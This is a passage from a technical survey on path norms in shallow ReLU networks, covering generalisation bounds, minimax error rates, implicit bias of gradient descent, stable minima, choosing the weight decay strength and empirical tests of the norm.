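With their sample size of n = 13,007, inputs of length 1 and δ = 0.05, a path norm of 10 gives a bound of 0.39 + 0.05 = 0.44. A path norm of 100 gives about 3.6, which is vacuous because the loss can't exceed 1. The bound is below 1 only if the path norm is less than about 25.8. With a path norm of 100, we would need about 17 million examples to bring the bound down to 0.1.

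The loss here is the ramp loss. For labels y of +1 or −1, it is 0 if y f(x) is above 1, 1 if y f(x) is negative, and 1 − y f(x) in between. It is never smaller than the classification error, so the test error is at most the training ramp loss plus the bound on the gap. Doubling all the output weights leaves the classifications unchanged and can only lower the ramp loss on correctly classified examples, but it also doubles the path norm, which increases the bound on the gap. A small path norm is therefore useful only if the network still separates the classes by a clear margin.

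Much of a wide network's path norm may come from its initialisation rather than the data. The common Kaiming initialisation draws each input weight with variance 2/d and each output weight with variance 2/m. Each w_j then has a length of about √2, and the path norm before training is about 1.6√m. This is 13 for 64 neurons and about 820 for 2¹⁸ (262,144) neurons. With 13,007 examples, the bound is vacuous before training at about 260 neurons.

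### Measuring distance from the starting weights

Lei and Xie's remedy is to measure how far the input weights have moved from their starting values w_j⁰. They replace the path norm with

κ₀ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖.

The output weights still count in full, because in trained networks their distance from the start is close to their total size, so subtracting the starting values would gain little. For one output and a loss between 0 and 1, Lei and Xie prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most

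(‖v‖/n)√[Σ_j Σ_i (w_j⁰·x_i)₊²] + (κ₀/n)√(Σ_i ‖x_i‖²) + √[ln(1/δ)/n].

The proof splits the network into two parts. The first part combines the starting input weights with the trained output weights. Its neurons are fixed, so it is a linear model, and its complexity is the first term of the bound. The second part is the change in each neuron's output since the start of training. The earlier derivation doesn't work here because it rescales neurons, and we can't rescale a neuron whose starting weights are fixed. The proof instead divides each neuron's change in output by the distance its weights have moved. This ratio is at most ‖x‖ because the ReLU never changes faster than its input.

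The maximum over directions becomes a maximum over m neurons, each with its own starting point, and over the distances they have moved. Lei and Xie treat neurons that have barely moved as a separate case and sort the rest into shells, each twice as far from the starting point as the one before. Combining the neurons and shells adds a factor of about √(ln m), so the width affects this part of the bound only slightly. The argument doesn't depend on the scaling property of the ReLU, so it also covers activations such as the sigmoid.

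Earlier bounds of this kind measured movement by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squares over all the weights, and some also contained a factor of √m. If every output weight is 1/√m and only one neuron has moved, κ₀ is smaller than the product of the Frobenius norms by a factor of √m, which is 100 for 10,000 neurons. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the complexity of ReLU networks with limited Frobenius norms that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so no analysis of that class can give a much smaller bound.

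### Testing the new bound

Lei and Xie tested the bound on two binary classification tasks, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 in 13,007 MNIST images and airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They scaled every input to length 1 and trained two-layer ReLU networks with stochastic gradient descent, using five random seeds. The widths ran from 2⁶ to 2¹⁸ neurons on MNIST and from 2⁶ to 2¹⁷ on CIFAR-10. The widest network had more than 268 million weights, about 20,000 for each training example.

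On MNIST, κ₀ was much smaller than the ordinary path norm and changed little with width. With all constants included, the new bound stayed below 1 in every setting. None of the earlier bounds did, including the one based on the ordinary path norm and seven others based on counting weights or on other norms. This is an advance, since most bounds for networks of this size are far above 1 and therefore vacuous.

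A bound below 1 is still a weak guarantee on these tasks. Guessing between two equally common classes has an error rate of 0.5, so a bound of 0.8 does not show that a network beats guessing. The comparison also covers only the generalisation gap, so to bound the test error we have to add the training ramp loss, which can be large if the network's outputs are still small.

Training was short, stopping once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the MNIST data or 50 through the CIFAR-10 data. With batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.001, the limits are about 1,000 steps on MNIST and 2,000 on CIFAR-10. Weights trained this briefly will be close to where they started. A very wide network whose weights barely move also behaves much like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, so the tests may be weak evidence about networks that learn new directions. The tasks are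 also easy, and harder ones would probably require the weights to move further.

Lei and Xie write that the first term of the bound does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, but this seems to depend on the version of Kaiming initialisation. If input weights start with variance 2/d, the sum of (w_j⁰·x_i)₊² over the neurons is about m/d for an input of length 1, so the term grows like √m. For 2¹⁸ neurons on the MNIST task, the term would be about 0.7, including its constants, if the output weights keep roughly their initial size. With four times as many neurons, it would exceed 1 by itself.

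Weight decay also doesn't penalise the new norm, κ₀, because it pulls the input weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. We could penalise ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖² + v_j² instead, but rescaling a neuron would no longer balance the two terms, so this penalty would not reduce to κ₀ in the way that weight decay reduces to the path norm. κ₀ also depends on the starting weights, so two networks that compute the same function can have very different values of κ₀. The convex programs and the description of which functions have a small norm therefore don't apply to κ₀.

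### Predicting error from the norm of the target

An a priori bound limits the error before training, using the path norm of the function we want to learn. Suppose this target has path norm at most C, and we choose the network with the lowest training loss among those with path norm at most C. The target is one of the candidates, so the chosen network's training loss is no higher than the target's. The gap bound then implies that the chosen network's expected loss exceeds the target's by at most a constant times C/√n, apart from random fluctuations.

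Bach used the variation norm in this way to show that penalised networks adapt to targets that depend on only a few directions. Adding input dimensions does not raise the norm of such a target. For example, the ridge (1 − |u·x|)₊ has path norm 2 + 2√2 ≈ 4.83, counting biases, in both 2 and 2,000 dimensions, so the error bound is the same for input vectors of the same Euclidean norm.

The rate 1/√n is not the best possible. Parhi and Nowak study regression with squared loss, where the inputs lie in the unit ball and the targets are f(x_i) plus independent Gaussian noise. Their networks have free biases and a free linear term, and the R-norm of f on the ball is at most C. Fitting the data under the same limit on the norm gives a mean squared error that falls at the rate

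n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors. It also grows with C, almost in proportion when d is large.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. A network with m neurons can approximate any function in this class with an error of order m^(−(d+3)/(2d)), so its squared error is of order m^(−(d+3)/d). Estimating the weights of m neurons from noisy data adds an error of order m/n. These two errors are equal when m is about n^(d/(2d+3)), and both are then of the order stated above. The proof itself uses the approximation result to count how many functions are needed to approximate every function in the class to a given accuracy, and does not choose a width.

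Parhi and Nowak also prove that this rate is minimax up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no method can guarantee a better rate for every function in the class. The lower bound assumes inputs drawn uniformly from the ball, and the upper bound also holds in that setting once n is large enough.

### The gap between networks and kernel methods

In kernel regression with a fixed kernel and penalty strength, the predictions are linear in the targets, so doubling every y_i doubles every prediction. Parhi and Nowak prove that for any method whose predictions are linear in the targets, the worst-case error over the same class falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the table compares the exponents and how many times larger n must be to cut the error to a tenth.

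| Inputs | Exponent, networks | Growth in n | Exponent, linear methods | Growth in n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.75 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 25 | 0.60 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 59 | 0.23 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 94 | 0.03 | 2 × 10³⁴ |

With one input there is hardly any difference. With ten, linear methods are already impractical for the hardest functions in the class.

The reason is that these functions can be rough in one place or direction and smooth elsewhere, while a linear method applies the same amount of smoothing whatever the targets are. In one dimension, Parhi and Nowak fitted a function that oscillates quickly in some regions and slowly in others. The ReLU network fitted both kinds of region, whereas a cubic smoothing spline flattened the fast oscillations when the penalty was strong and followed the noise in the slow regions when it was weak.

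They ran a similar comparison with two inputs. The network and a thin-plate spline, which is a kernel method, both did well on a smooth sum of three Gaussian bumps, but only the network did well on a triangular wave that varies in a single direction. These results are only illustrative, because they tuned the penalty by hand and judged the fits by eye.

With one input, other nonlinear methods, such as locally adaptive splines and wavelet shrinkage, also reach the optimal rate. The lower bound for kernel methods concerns the hardest functions, so these methods need not do worse than networks on every function. Parhi and Nowak conclude that approximations such as the neural tangent kernel miss what networks do in practice. Their theorem supports this for networks at the global minimum of the penalised problem, but a network whose weights barely change during training could still behave like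 a kernel method.

### Refinements from 2024 to 2026

Parhi and Nowak's rate omits a constant whose dependence on the number of inputs, d, is unknown. If the constant grows exponentially with d, the promising exponent means little in high dimensions. Liu and colleagues accept a slightly slower rate, n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), to make this dependence explicit. For d of at least 5, their error bound contains a factor of only about d^(1/3). With ten inputs and a million examples, the slower rate is worse by a factor of only about 1.3. Their result uses the ℓ1 path norm and allows noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

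The bound also contains a term of order B²/m, where B is the limit on the path norm. This term is the error from approximating the target with only m neurons, so extra width lowers the bound.

Also in 2024, Yang and Zhou proved that training with the Euclidean path norm reaches the faster minimax rate for bounded or Gaussian noise. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) extends this to the ℓ1 path norm, to all noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and to powers of the ReLU. For the activation (z)₊^k, the rate is n^(−(d+2k+1)/(2d+2k+1)) up to a logarithmic factor, which matches Parhi and Nowak's rate when k = 1. The theorem applies to the network's predictions after they are clipped to a fixed range, so that a few extreme outputs can't dominate the error.

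The same paper covers targets too rough to have a finite norm. For ReLU networks and functions with α bounded derivatives, where α is a whole number below (d + 3)/2, the penalised network reaches the rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)), again up to a logarithmic factor. No method can achieve a better rate, but it is slow. With ten inputs and one derivative the exponent is 1/6, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a million times as many examples.

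### The assumptions behind the rates

All the fast rates assume that the target has a small norm. Claims that networks escape the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data needed as the input dimension d increases, hold only if that norm stays small as d grows. But the norm can grow exponentially with d, as it does for a bump with a flat top, and C then makes the error bound enormous even though the exponent of n stays near ½. We usually can't check the assumption on real data, because we don't know the target. Measuring the path norm of a trained network doesn't verify it either, because a network with a finite path norm can exactly fit any finite set of examples with distinct inputs, even if the labels are random.

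The rates also assume that training finds a global minimum of the penalised problem, with the penalty strength matched to the noise and the target. The a posteriori bounds need neither assumption, because they hold for whatever weights training produces. Liu and colleagues state that they assume a global minimum, and they suggest Pilanci and Ergen's convex program, with an ℓ1 penalty on each block, for finding one. Stopping an accelerated solver after T steps adds an error of order 1/T². But the program's size grows exponentially with the rank of the data, so the guarantee is practical only when the rank is very low.

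## Deciding whether the penalty has to be applied explicitly

The error rates in the last section assume that training minimises the loss and the path norm together. Many people train networks without weight decay, but gradient descent may still favour a small path norm, an effect known as implicit bias. In classification, this happens under fairly general conditions, though slowly. In regression, researchers have proved it only for special cases. If the labels are noisy, even the exact fit with the smallest norm can predict badly, so an explicit penalty is the safer choice.

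### Classification and the margin

Suppose the labels y_i are +1 or −1 and the loss on each example is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y_i f(x_i))). Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, and the question is what their ratios approach during training.

The margin is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) over the training examples. Doubling every weight of a two-layer network multiplies the margin by four, so we divide the margin by the sum of squared weights to get a normalised margin. This scaling holds only if the network has no biases, or if its biases act as weights on a constant input.

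Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study gradient flow after the total logistic loss has fallen below ln 2, which guarantees that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the true normalised margin goes to zero. This follows from splitting the weights' movement into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it. Lengthening alone leaves the normalised margin unchanged, and Lyu and Li prove that any turning raises the smoothed version.

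They also prove that every limiting direction of the weights is a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½ Σ_j (v_j² + ‖w_j‖²), subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

By the rescaling argument, the minimum value here is the smallest path norm that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, much as a point of zero gradient does for an unconstrained one. Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that a KKT point need not be even a local minimum.

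Without an explicit penalty, training can end with a larger path norm than the margin requires. Let the inputs be x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1), both labelled +1, and take two neurons with positive output weights. If w_1 starts at (1, −0.1) and w_2 at (−0.1, 1), each neuron is on for only one example. Training increases the first entry of w_1 but never changes the second, so the neuron never switches on for x_2. The directions of the two neurons approach (1, 0) and (0, 1), where a margin of 1 requires a path norm of 2. A single neuron along the diagonal achieves the same margin with a path norm of 1.41.

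Other papers sometimes overstate the theorem. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that gradient flow converges to a minimum-norm fit, but the theorem guarantees only a KKT point. For ReLU networks it covers only gradient flow, because the version for gradient descent with finite steps requires a smoother activation.

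Convergence is slow too. In a two-layer network, the loss falls like 1/(t ln t) and the sum of squared weights grows only like ln t. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 and was still rising. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. For a linear classifier, Vardi notes that the distance from the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks like 1/ln T after T steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. Good predictions may come much sooner, since most examples can have a large margin long before the smallest margin reaches its limit.

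### What infinite width adds

In the two-neuron example, training failed because neither neuron started out active on both examples. A very wide network has neurons near every direction, including the diagonal, and these grow faster. For a neuron with balanced weights, a positive output weight, direction u and magnitude a, gradient flow gives

da/dt = 2a Σ_i r_i (u·x_i)₊,

where r_i is the rate at which the loss falls as the prediction f(x_i) rises. The sum is the one in the dual constraint. If r_1 = r_2 = r, it equals 1.41r for the diagonal neuron and r for a neuron along either axis. The magnitude of the diagonal neuron therefore grows roughly like the 1.41th power of the others, and it ends up with almost all the weight.

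In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) prove a version of this idea for infinitely wide networks trained without a penalty. If the starting weights cover every direction and training converges, the limit has the largest margin among all functions with the same variation norm. This is a global optimum, which Lyu and Li's theorem does not guarantee.

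The main theorem assumes that the relative influence of the training examples and the distribution of weight over directions both converge, but nobody has proved either in this setting. It also requires a differentiable activation, such as the squared ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU, Chizat and Bach have a partial result that replaces the training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and makes a stronger convergence assumption. None of these results gives a sufficient width or training time.

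In a simpler problem, the neurons' directions stay fixed and only their magnitudes change. With the exponential loss and suitable step sizes, the best margin so far then approaches its maximum at the rate ln t/√t, where t is the number of steps. But the number of neurons a network with fixed directions needs may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this result doesn't explain why ordinary training succeeds.

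In Chizat and Bach's experiments, networks of 1,000 neurons classified points from nine clusters whose positions depended on two coordinates; the other coordinates were random. Training only the output layer leads to the maximum-margin classifier in Bach's kernel space F₂. Training both layers gave lower test error in high dimensions. In a two-dimensional example with large starting weights, the classifier first approached a kernel solution and only later the one with the largest margin in variation norm. The stopping time can therefore determine which norm training favours, even with the same data and loss.

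### Regression without a penalty

With squared loss, the weights stop moving once the network fits the data, so their final values depend on where they started. Vardi describes this effect in a simple linear model where each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, p_k² − q_k². The model resembles a network whose neurons have fixed directions. Gradient flow from tiny starting weights finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, as the lasso would. Gradient flow from very large starting weights finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as a kernel method would.

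Training also has to find the directions in a ReLU network. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, solve this problem for mutually perpendicular training inputs. With small starting weights, gradient flow reaches zero loss and favours the fit with the smallest variation norm. The neurons first turn towards particular directions while their weights are still small, and the network then passes close to a series of saddle points.

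The growth formula shows why small initial weights help. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets (3, 4), the initial residuals are about (3, 4). The sum Σ_i r_i (u·x_i)₊ is 5 for the direction (0.6, 0.8), but at most 4 for a neuron that is on for only one example. If the weights start small enough and some neuron is on for both examples, that neuron fits the data before the others have grown. Its magnitude is then 5, which is the smallest path norm of any network that fits these targets.

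Perpendicular inputs require n ≤ d, which rules out most large data sets. In general, no such result can hold exactly. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) ask whether gradient flow on a single neuron (w·x)₊ always picks the exact fit that minimises some function R(w). They prove that, starting from zero, the only such functions are constant for all nonzero w, so they cannot determine which fit training picks. They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, apart from the known tendency of the two layers to stay balanced.

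This can happen when w still reflects examples that no longer matter. Suppose the neuron is on for an example with target 0, so training pushes w away from that example. If updates from the other examples later turn the neuron off for this one, the push stops but its effect on w remains, although a minimum-norm solution would not need it.

For the single neuron, an approximate guarantee does exist. Vardi and Shamir prove that when gradient flow from zero reaches an exact fit, the length of w is at most twice the smallest possible. No comparable guarantee is known for general two-layer networks. According to Vardi, later work refuted the conjecture that gradient flow from small weights always minimises the trace norm even in matrix factorisation, the linear case that first suggested a norm-based bias. Gradient flow there appears to behave more like a greedy search for a low-rank matrix.

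### Large steps and rarely active neurons

Gradient descent takes steps of a finite size η, which creates another implicit bias. If the loss has curvature h in some direction near a minimum, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. The distance grows if h is above 2/η. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima where the largest curvature is at most 2/η, called stable minima. In practice, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η during training and stays there.

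Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that stable minima have a small weighted path norm. Their networks have free biases and a trained output constant, and the loss is the average of ½(f(x_i) − y_i)². If the network fits the data exactly, the largest curvature is at least the squared length of the average gradient of f over the training inputs. This average gradient has three kinds of entry:

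- the entry for the output constant is 1;
- the entry for v_j is ‖w_j‖p_j e_j, where p_j is the share of examples for which neuron j is on and e_j is the average of u_j·x_i + t_j over those examples;
- the entries for w_j and b_j together have length |v_j|p_j√(1 + ‖c_j‖²), where c_j is the average input for which the neuron is on.

We now add the squares and apply the same inequality between arithmetic and geometric means that turned weight decay into a path norm. The curvature is at least 1 + 2 Σ_j |v_j|‖w_j‖g_j, with g_j = p_j² e_j √(1 + ‖c_j‖²). Since it is also at most 2/η,

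Σ_j |v_j|‖w_j‖g_j ≤ 1/η − ½.

If the fit is not exact, the right side gains a term proportional to the square root of the loss. Liang and colleagues define the final weight as the smaller of g_j and the same quantity for the neuron's mirror image, which is active where the neuron is inactive. The two neurons differ only by a linear function, which does not affect the norm Liang and colleagues use.

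The factor p_j² allows a neuron that is active on few examples to have a large path norm while contributing little to the bound. If the other factors are equal, a neuron active on only one of 512 examples can have a path norm 65,536 times as large as that of a neuron active on 256 of them, for the same contribution. Weight decay penalises both neurons in full, regardless of how many examples activate them.

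The loophole is worse in high dimensions because a neuron can cut off a few examples in more directions. For inputs spread evenly over the unit ball in d dimensions, the weight of a neuron at offset t is roughly proportional to (1 − |t|)^(d+2). At a distance of 0.1 from the edge of the ball, this factor is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten.

Liang and colleagues use such neurons to prove a lower bound on the error. Consider a cap of the ball with depth ε² and width about ε. A neuron that is on only in this cap and reaches height 1 has an ordinary path norm of 1/ε², but its weighted norm is only about ε^(2d+2). About ε^(−(d−1)) separate caps fit around the ball, and we can choose a positive or negative bump in each one while keeping the total weighted norm small. Each cap contains about nε^(d+1) training examples. If ε is about n^(−1/(d+1)), that is roughly one noisy example per cap,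 which is not enough to tell the sign reliably. The caps fill about ε² of the ball, so for two or more inputs the mean squared error is at least of order

n^(−2/(d+1)).

With ten inputs, cutting this error to a tenth takes about 316,000 times as many examples, compared with 59 times at the rate for an explicit limit on the path norm. However, the two rates apply to different classes of target. The hard functions here have enormous ordinary path norms, so the bound does not prove that stable minima do badly on targets with small path norms. Liang and colleagues also prove that the generalisation gap of stable minima goes to zero as n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)) up to logarithmic factors, so large steps do limit overfitting, though perhaps very weakly.

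### The experiments with and without weight decay

The experiments used a target with a small norm, a linear function of slope 1 with added noise. In one series, Liang and colleagues varied the number of examples, n, from 32 to 512 and the number of inputs from one to five. With five inputs, the error fell only as n^(−0.1) without weight decay, but faster than n^(−0.5) with it.

In a more detailed test, they trained 2,048 neurons on 512 examples with ten inputs and noise of variance 1. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the curvature hovered around 2/η ≈ 2.2. Each neuron ended up active on at most 10 percent of the examples but kept large weights, a pattern they call neural shattering. With η = 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, every neuron stayed active and the weights stayed small. They report errors of 1.105 without weight decay and 0.055 with it.

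These figures appear as mean squared error in a caption and as training error in the text. They are probably errors against the noiseless target at the training inputs, where a network that reproduces noise of variance 1 has an error of about 1. If they were errors on the noisy training labels, 0.055 would mean that the penalised network had fitted nearly all the noise, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The paper also distinguishes the two quantities in another experiment, where the training loss falls with dimension while the training mean squared error rises.

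On this reading, a model that always predicts zero would have an error of about 1/(d + 2) = 0.083, and ordinary linear regression would have one of about 0.02. The unpenalised network did far worse than predicting zero, so it overfitted severely. But the penalised network was only about a third better than predicting zero, which suggests that the penalty was too strong. The two runs also used very different step sizes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

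### Where training with weight decay can stop

Even with the penalty, gradient descent can stop at a stationary point that is not the global minimum. Ergen and Pilanci's result, discussed earlier, implies that the weights at such a point are still the best possible for the network's own activation patterns, so only the choice of patterns can be wrong.

The two neurons that were each on for one example illustrate this. With targets (3, 4), loss ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² and λ = 1, their predictions settle at 2 and 3, where the objective is 6. A neuron that is on for both examples would lower the objective to 4.5. Weight decay shrinks the small negative entries of w_1 and w_2 towards zero but never makes them positive, so neither neuron switches on for the other example.

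Wider networks have fewer such traps. *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) describes how the set of optimal networks changes with width when the loss is strictly convex and biases are absent or penalised. Let m* be the critical width, and let M* be the size of the largest optimal network that pruning cannot reduce, meaning one whose neurons' outputs on the training data are linearly independent.

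| Width | Optimal networks |
|---|---|
| m* | Finitely many, all isolated |
| m* + 1 or more | Some are joined by continuous paths |
| M* | At least one is isolated |
| M* + 1 or more | None is isolated |
| The smaller of m* + M* and n + 1, or more | All are joined by continuous paths |

Their example has inputs −√3 and √3, both with target 1, a penalised bias and λ = 0.1. With one neuron, the optimal function is the constant 0.95. With two neurons, a second function is also optimal, and it predicts 0.95 at both training inputs but 0.475 halfway between them. With three neurons, we can move continuously from one function to the other without changing the objective's value.

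Kim and colleagues combine their result with earlier work to show that if m ≥ n + 1, there is a path from any starting weights to any global minimum along which the objective never rises. Gradient descent need not follow this path. In the example with targets (3, 4), a third neuron could grow along the diagonal and replace the other two, but if all its weights are exactly zero, its gradient is also zero and its weights stay at zero.

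For networks with one input and no biases, Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, find that the optimal networks form a connected set at every width m ≥ 3, with or without the penalty. In wide networks, the penalty reduces the set's dimension from 2m − 2 to m − 2 and keeps the weights bounded. It removes the freedom to rescale each neuron but leaves many ways to divide the same function among neurons.

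### Fitting noisy labels exactly

If explicit weight decay helps, a tiny amount might be enough. In regression, the penalised solution approaches a minimum-norm interpolant as λ goes to zero, and whether that interpolant predicts well depends on the noise. For classification with the logistic loss, Lyu and Li cite a result by Wei and colleagues that the penalised solution approaches the maximum margin in the same limit.

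Hanin (2021) described every minimum-norm interpolant for networks with one input, free biases and a free linear term. Between two neighbouring training points, the function is straight if the data bend in opposite directions at the two points. If the data bend in the same direction at both, the function can bend only in that direction. Hanin concluded that, without noise, these networks learn functions with a bounded slope as well as any method can, up to a constant factor.

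Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, prove an error bound for several input variables. Their norm, like that of Liang and colleagues, gives less weight to neurons that are active only near the edge of the unit ball. Let h be the largest distance from any point in the ball to the nearest training input. For ReLU networks, the root-mean-square error is at most a constant times h^(3/4) times the norm of the target. No better power of h is possible in the worst case if the training inputs are all at least a distance proportional to h from the edge.

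This rate is still slow in high dimensions, because halving h takes about 2^d times as many examples. But any interpolating network whose norm is within a fixed multiple of the target's norm achieves the same rate, so training does not have to minimise the norm exactly. An approximate implicit bias, such as the factor of two for a single neuron, would be enough if it held for whole networks.

Noise removes this protection, because the norm needed to fit noisy labels can be much larger than the norm of the target. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) shows that, for one-dimensional inputs, the absolute error of the minimum-norm interpolant stays bounded with high probability, though it does not fall to the level of the best predictor. The squared error, however, grows without limit as more data arrive.

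Spikes between pairs of closely spaced points explain the difference. Suppose the true function is zero, but noise gives the points x = −0.1, 0, 1 and 1.1 the targets 0, 1, 1 and 0. The slope is 10 on the left pair and −10 on the right. With penalised biases and a free linear term, the exact fit with the smallest penalty continues both lines until they meet at x = 0.5, where it reaches 6. If the points in each pair are 0.01 apart, the peak rises to 51.

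| Distance within each pair | Height of the spike | Mean absolute error from 0 to 1 | Mean squared error from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 26 | 884 |

For randomly placed inputs, making both pairs ten times closer is about a hundred times less likely. This drop in probability outweighs the increase in absolute error, which is at most tenfold for large spikes. The squared error rises about a hundredfold, so ever rarer spikes keep adding to its average. With free biases, straight lines between the points have the same penalty as the spike, so the penalty doesn't determine which one training finds.

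With an explicit penalty of fixed strength, the network no longer has to fit every point. In the example, the slope changes by 20 at the spike, so removing the spike lowers the path norm by 20. Predicting zero everywhere gives a squared loss ½ Σ_i y_i² of 1, so the zero function has a lower penalised loss than the spike for any λ above 0.05.

### Choosing λ

The dual problem gives an upper limit for the search. With the loss ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² and biases absent or penalised, the zero network is optimal exactly when

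|Σ_i y_i (u·x_i)₊| ≤ λ for every unit direction u.

For the targets (3, 4) in the earlier example, this happens when λ is at least 5. The simpler upper bound Σ_i |y_i|‖x_i‖ is also safe, and we can start there and decrease λ on a logarithmic scale.

The noise level can be used to choose a starting value for λ. If the targets were pure noise ε_i, we would want λ to be at least the largest value of |Σ_i ε_i (u·x_i)₊|, so that no neuron could reduce the objective by fitting the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this largest value is on average at most 2σ√(Σ_i ‖x_i‖²), by the same argument that bounded the Rademacher complexity. With 512 inputs of length 1 and σ = 1, the bound is about 45. The sum for a neuron that captures a real pattern grows in proportion to n, while the sum for noise grows only like √n, so more data make it easier to find a λ that separates them. This is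 a rough guide, and a smaller λ may do better on held-out data.

The scale of λ also depends on conventions. If the loss averages over examples instead of summing, we divide these values by n. If the network's output is divided by α, as is common in wide networks, the λ at which the zero network becomes optimal falls by a factor of α. Eshima and Yamada prove that if α grows as a power of the width and λ shrinks more slowly than 1/α, the zero network eventually becomes the only optimum.

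In tests on yacht-resistance data, with networks of up to 2,048 neurons, stochastic gradient descent drove the weights to zero when λ was larger than 1/α, as the theory predicts, but Adam and AdamW did not. A value of λ that works with one optimiser may therefore be useless with another. An adaptive optimiser that avoids this collapse has not necessarily found a better solution to the same problem, because its effective penalty is different for each weight.

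Training may already regularise the network without an explicit penalty. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of this regularisation from the gradient of the loss at the final weights. If the network were at a minimum of the loss plus (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights, the loss gradient would be −λ times the weights. Fitting this relation by least squares gives an estimate of λ, and the quality of the fit shows how well a squared penalty describes the training procedure. The method recovered known penalties and the quadratic penalty that early stopping produces in linear regression. The paper also uses it to measure the effect of dropout.

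For a two-layer network, the estimate could show whether early stopping already has much of the effect of the penalty we were planning to add. But a good fit does not prove that training behaves like weight decay throughout.

We should make the final choice using held-out data, with λ = 0 among the candidates. For regression with noisy labels, the validation loss should match the one that matters in use, because an interpolating network can have a very large squared error even when its absolute error is acceptable. We should also try each λ with several step sizes. Otherwise, as in the comparison by Liang and colleagues, we cannot tell whether an improvement comes from the penalty or from smaller steps.

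## Testing whether the path norm explains generalisation in trained networks

The evidence that the path norm explains generalisation is mixed. It ranks trained networks better than most other norms do, but it can differ a millionfold between optimisers while test error hardly changes. Most of this evidence comes from deep networks, and from a different version of the norm than the one weight decay penalises. There appear to be no direct tests on two-layer networks at a global minimum.

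### What an explanation has to do

We can judge a proposed explanation by four standards:

- It gives a bound on test error that is better than guessing.
- Networks with a smaller norm have a smaller generalisation gap.
- The norm follows the gap when we add training data or corrupt the labels.
- If we change the norm and hold other things fixed, test error changes too.

To test the last standard, we need an intervention that acts during training, so that it changes which function the network learns. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a support vector machine, which picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A valid bound on its error rate grows with the length of that vector. If we multiply the vector by ten after training, the bound becomes ten times larger, but every classification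 stays the same. Scaling up a trained network's output likewise increases its path norm without changing its classifications, as we saw with the ramp loss.

Penalising the path norm could improve a network's predictions even if the norm does not explain why trained networks generalise. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for weight decay, which may improve predictions in one setting although the size of the weights is a poor guide to which of many trained networks predicts best. A penalty may also fail to help even if the norm does explain generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) points out that this can happen when the optimiser already keeps the norm small.

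### Measuring the norm with one forward pass

A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs has about 8 trillion paths from an input to an output, but we can still compute its path norm quickly. We square every weight, feed in an input of all ones, add up the outputs and take the square root. None of the numbers are negative, so every ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and the outputs add up to the sum over all paths of the product of the squared weights.

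The two-neuron network we used earlier has w_1 = (3, 4), v_1 = 1, w_2 = (0, −2) and v_2 = −3. If we ignore the biases, square every weight and set every input to 1, the hidden neurons receive 25 and 4. The output is 25 × 1 + 4 × 9 = 61. Its square root, 7.81, is the path regulariser φ_2, which is called the path norm in most of the studies below. Using absolute values instead of squares gives the ℓ1 path norm. The Euclidean path norm, which weight decay penalises, needs a square root between the layers.

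The choice matters when we compare networks of different widths, because splitting neurons lowers φ_2 but not the Euclidean path norm.

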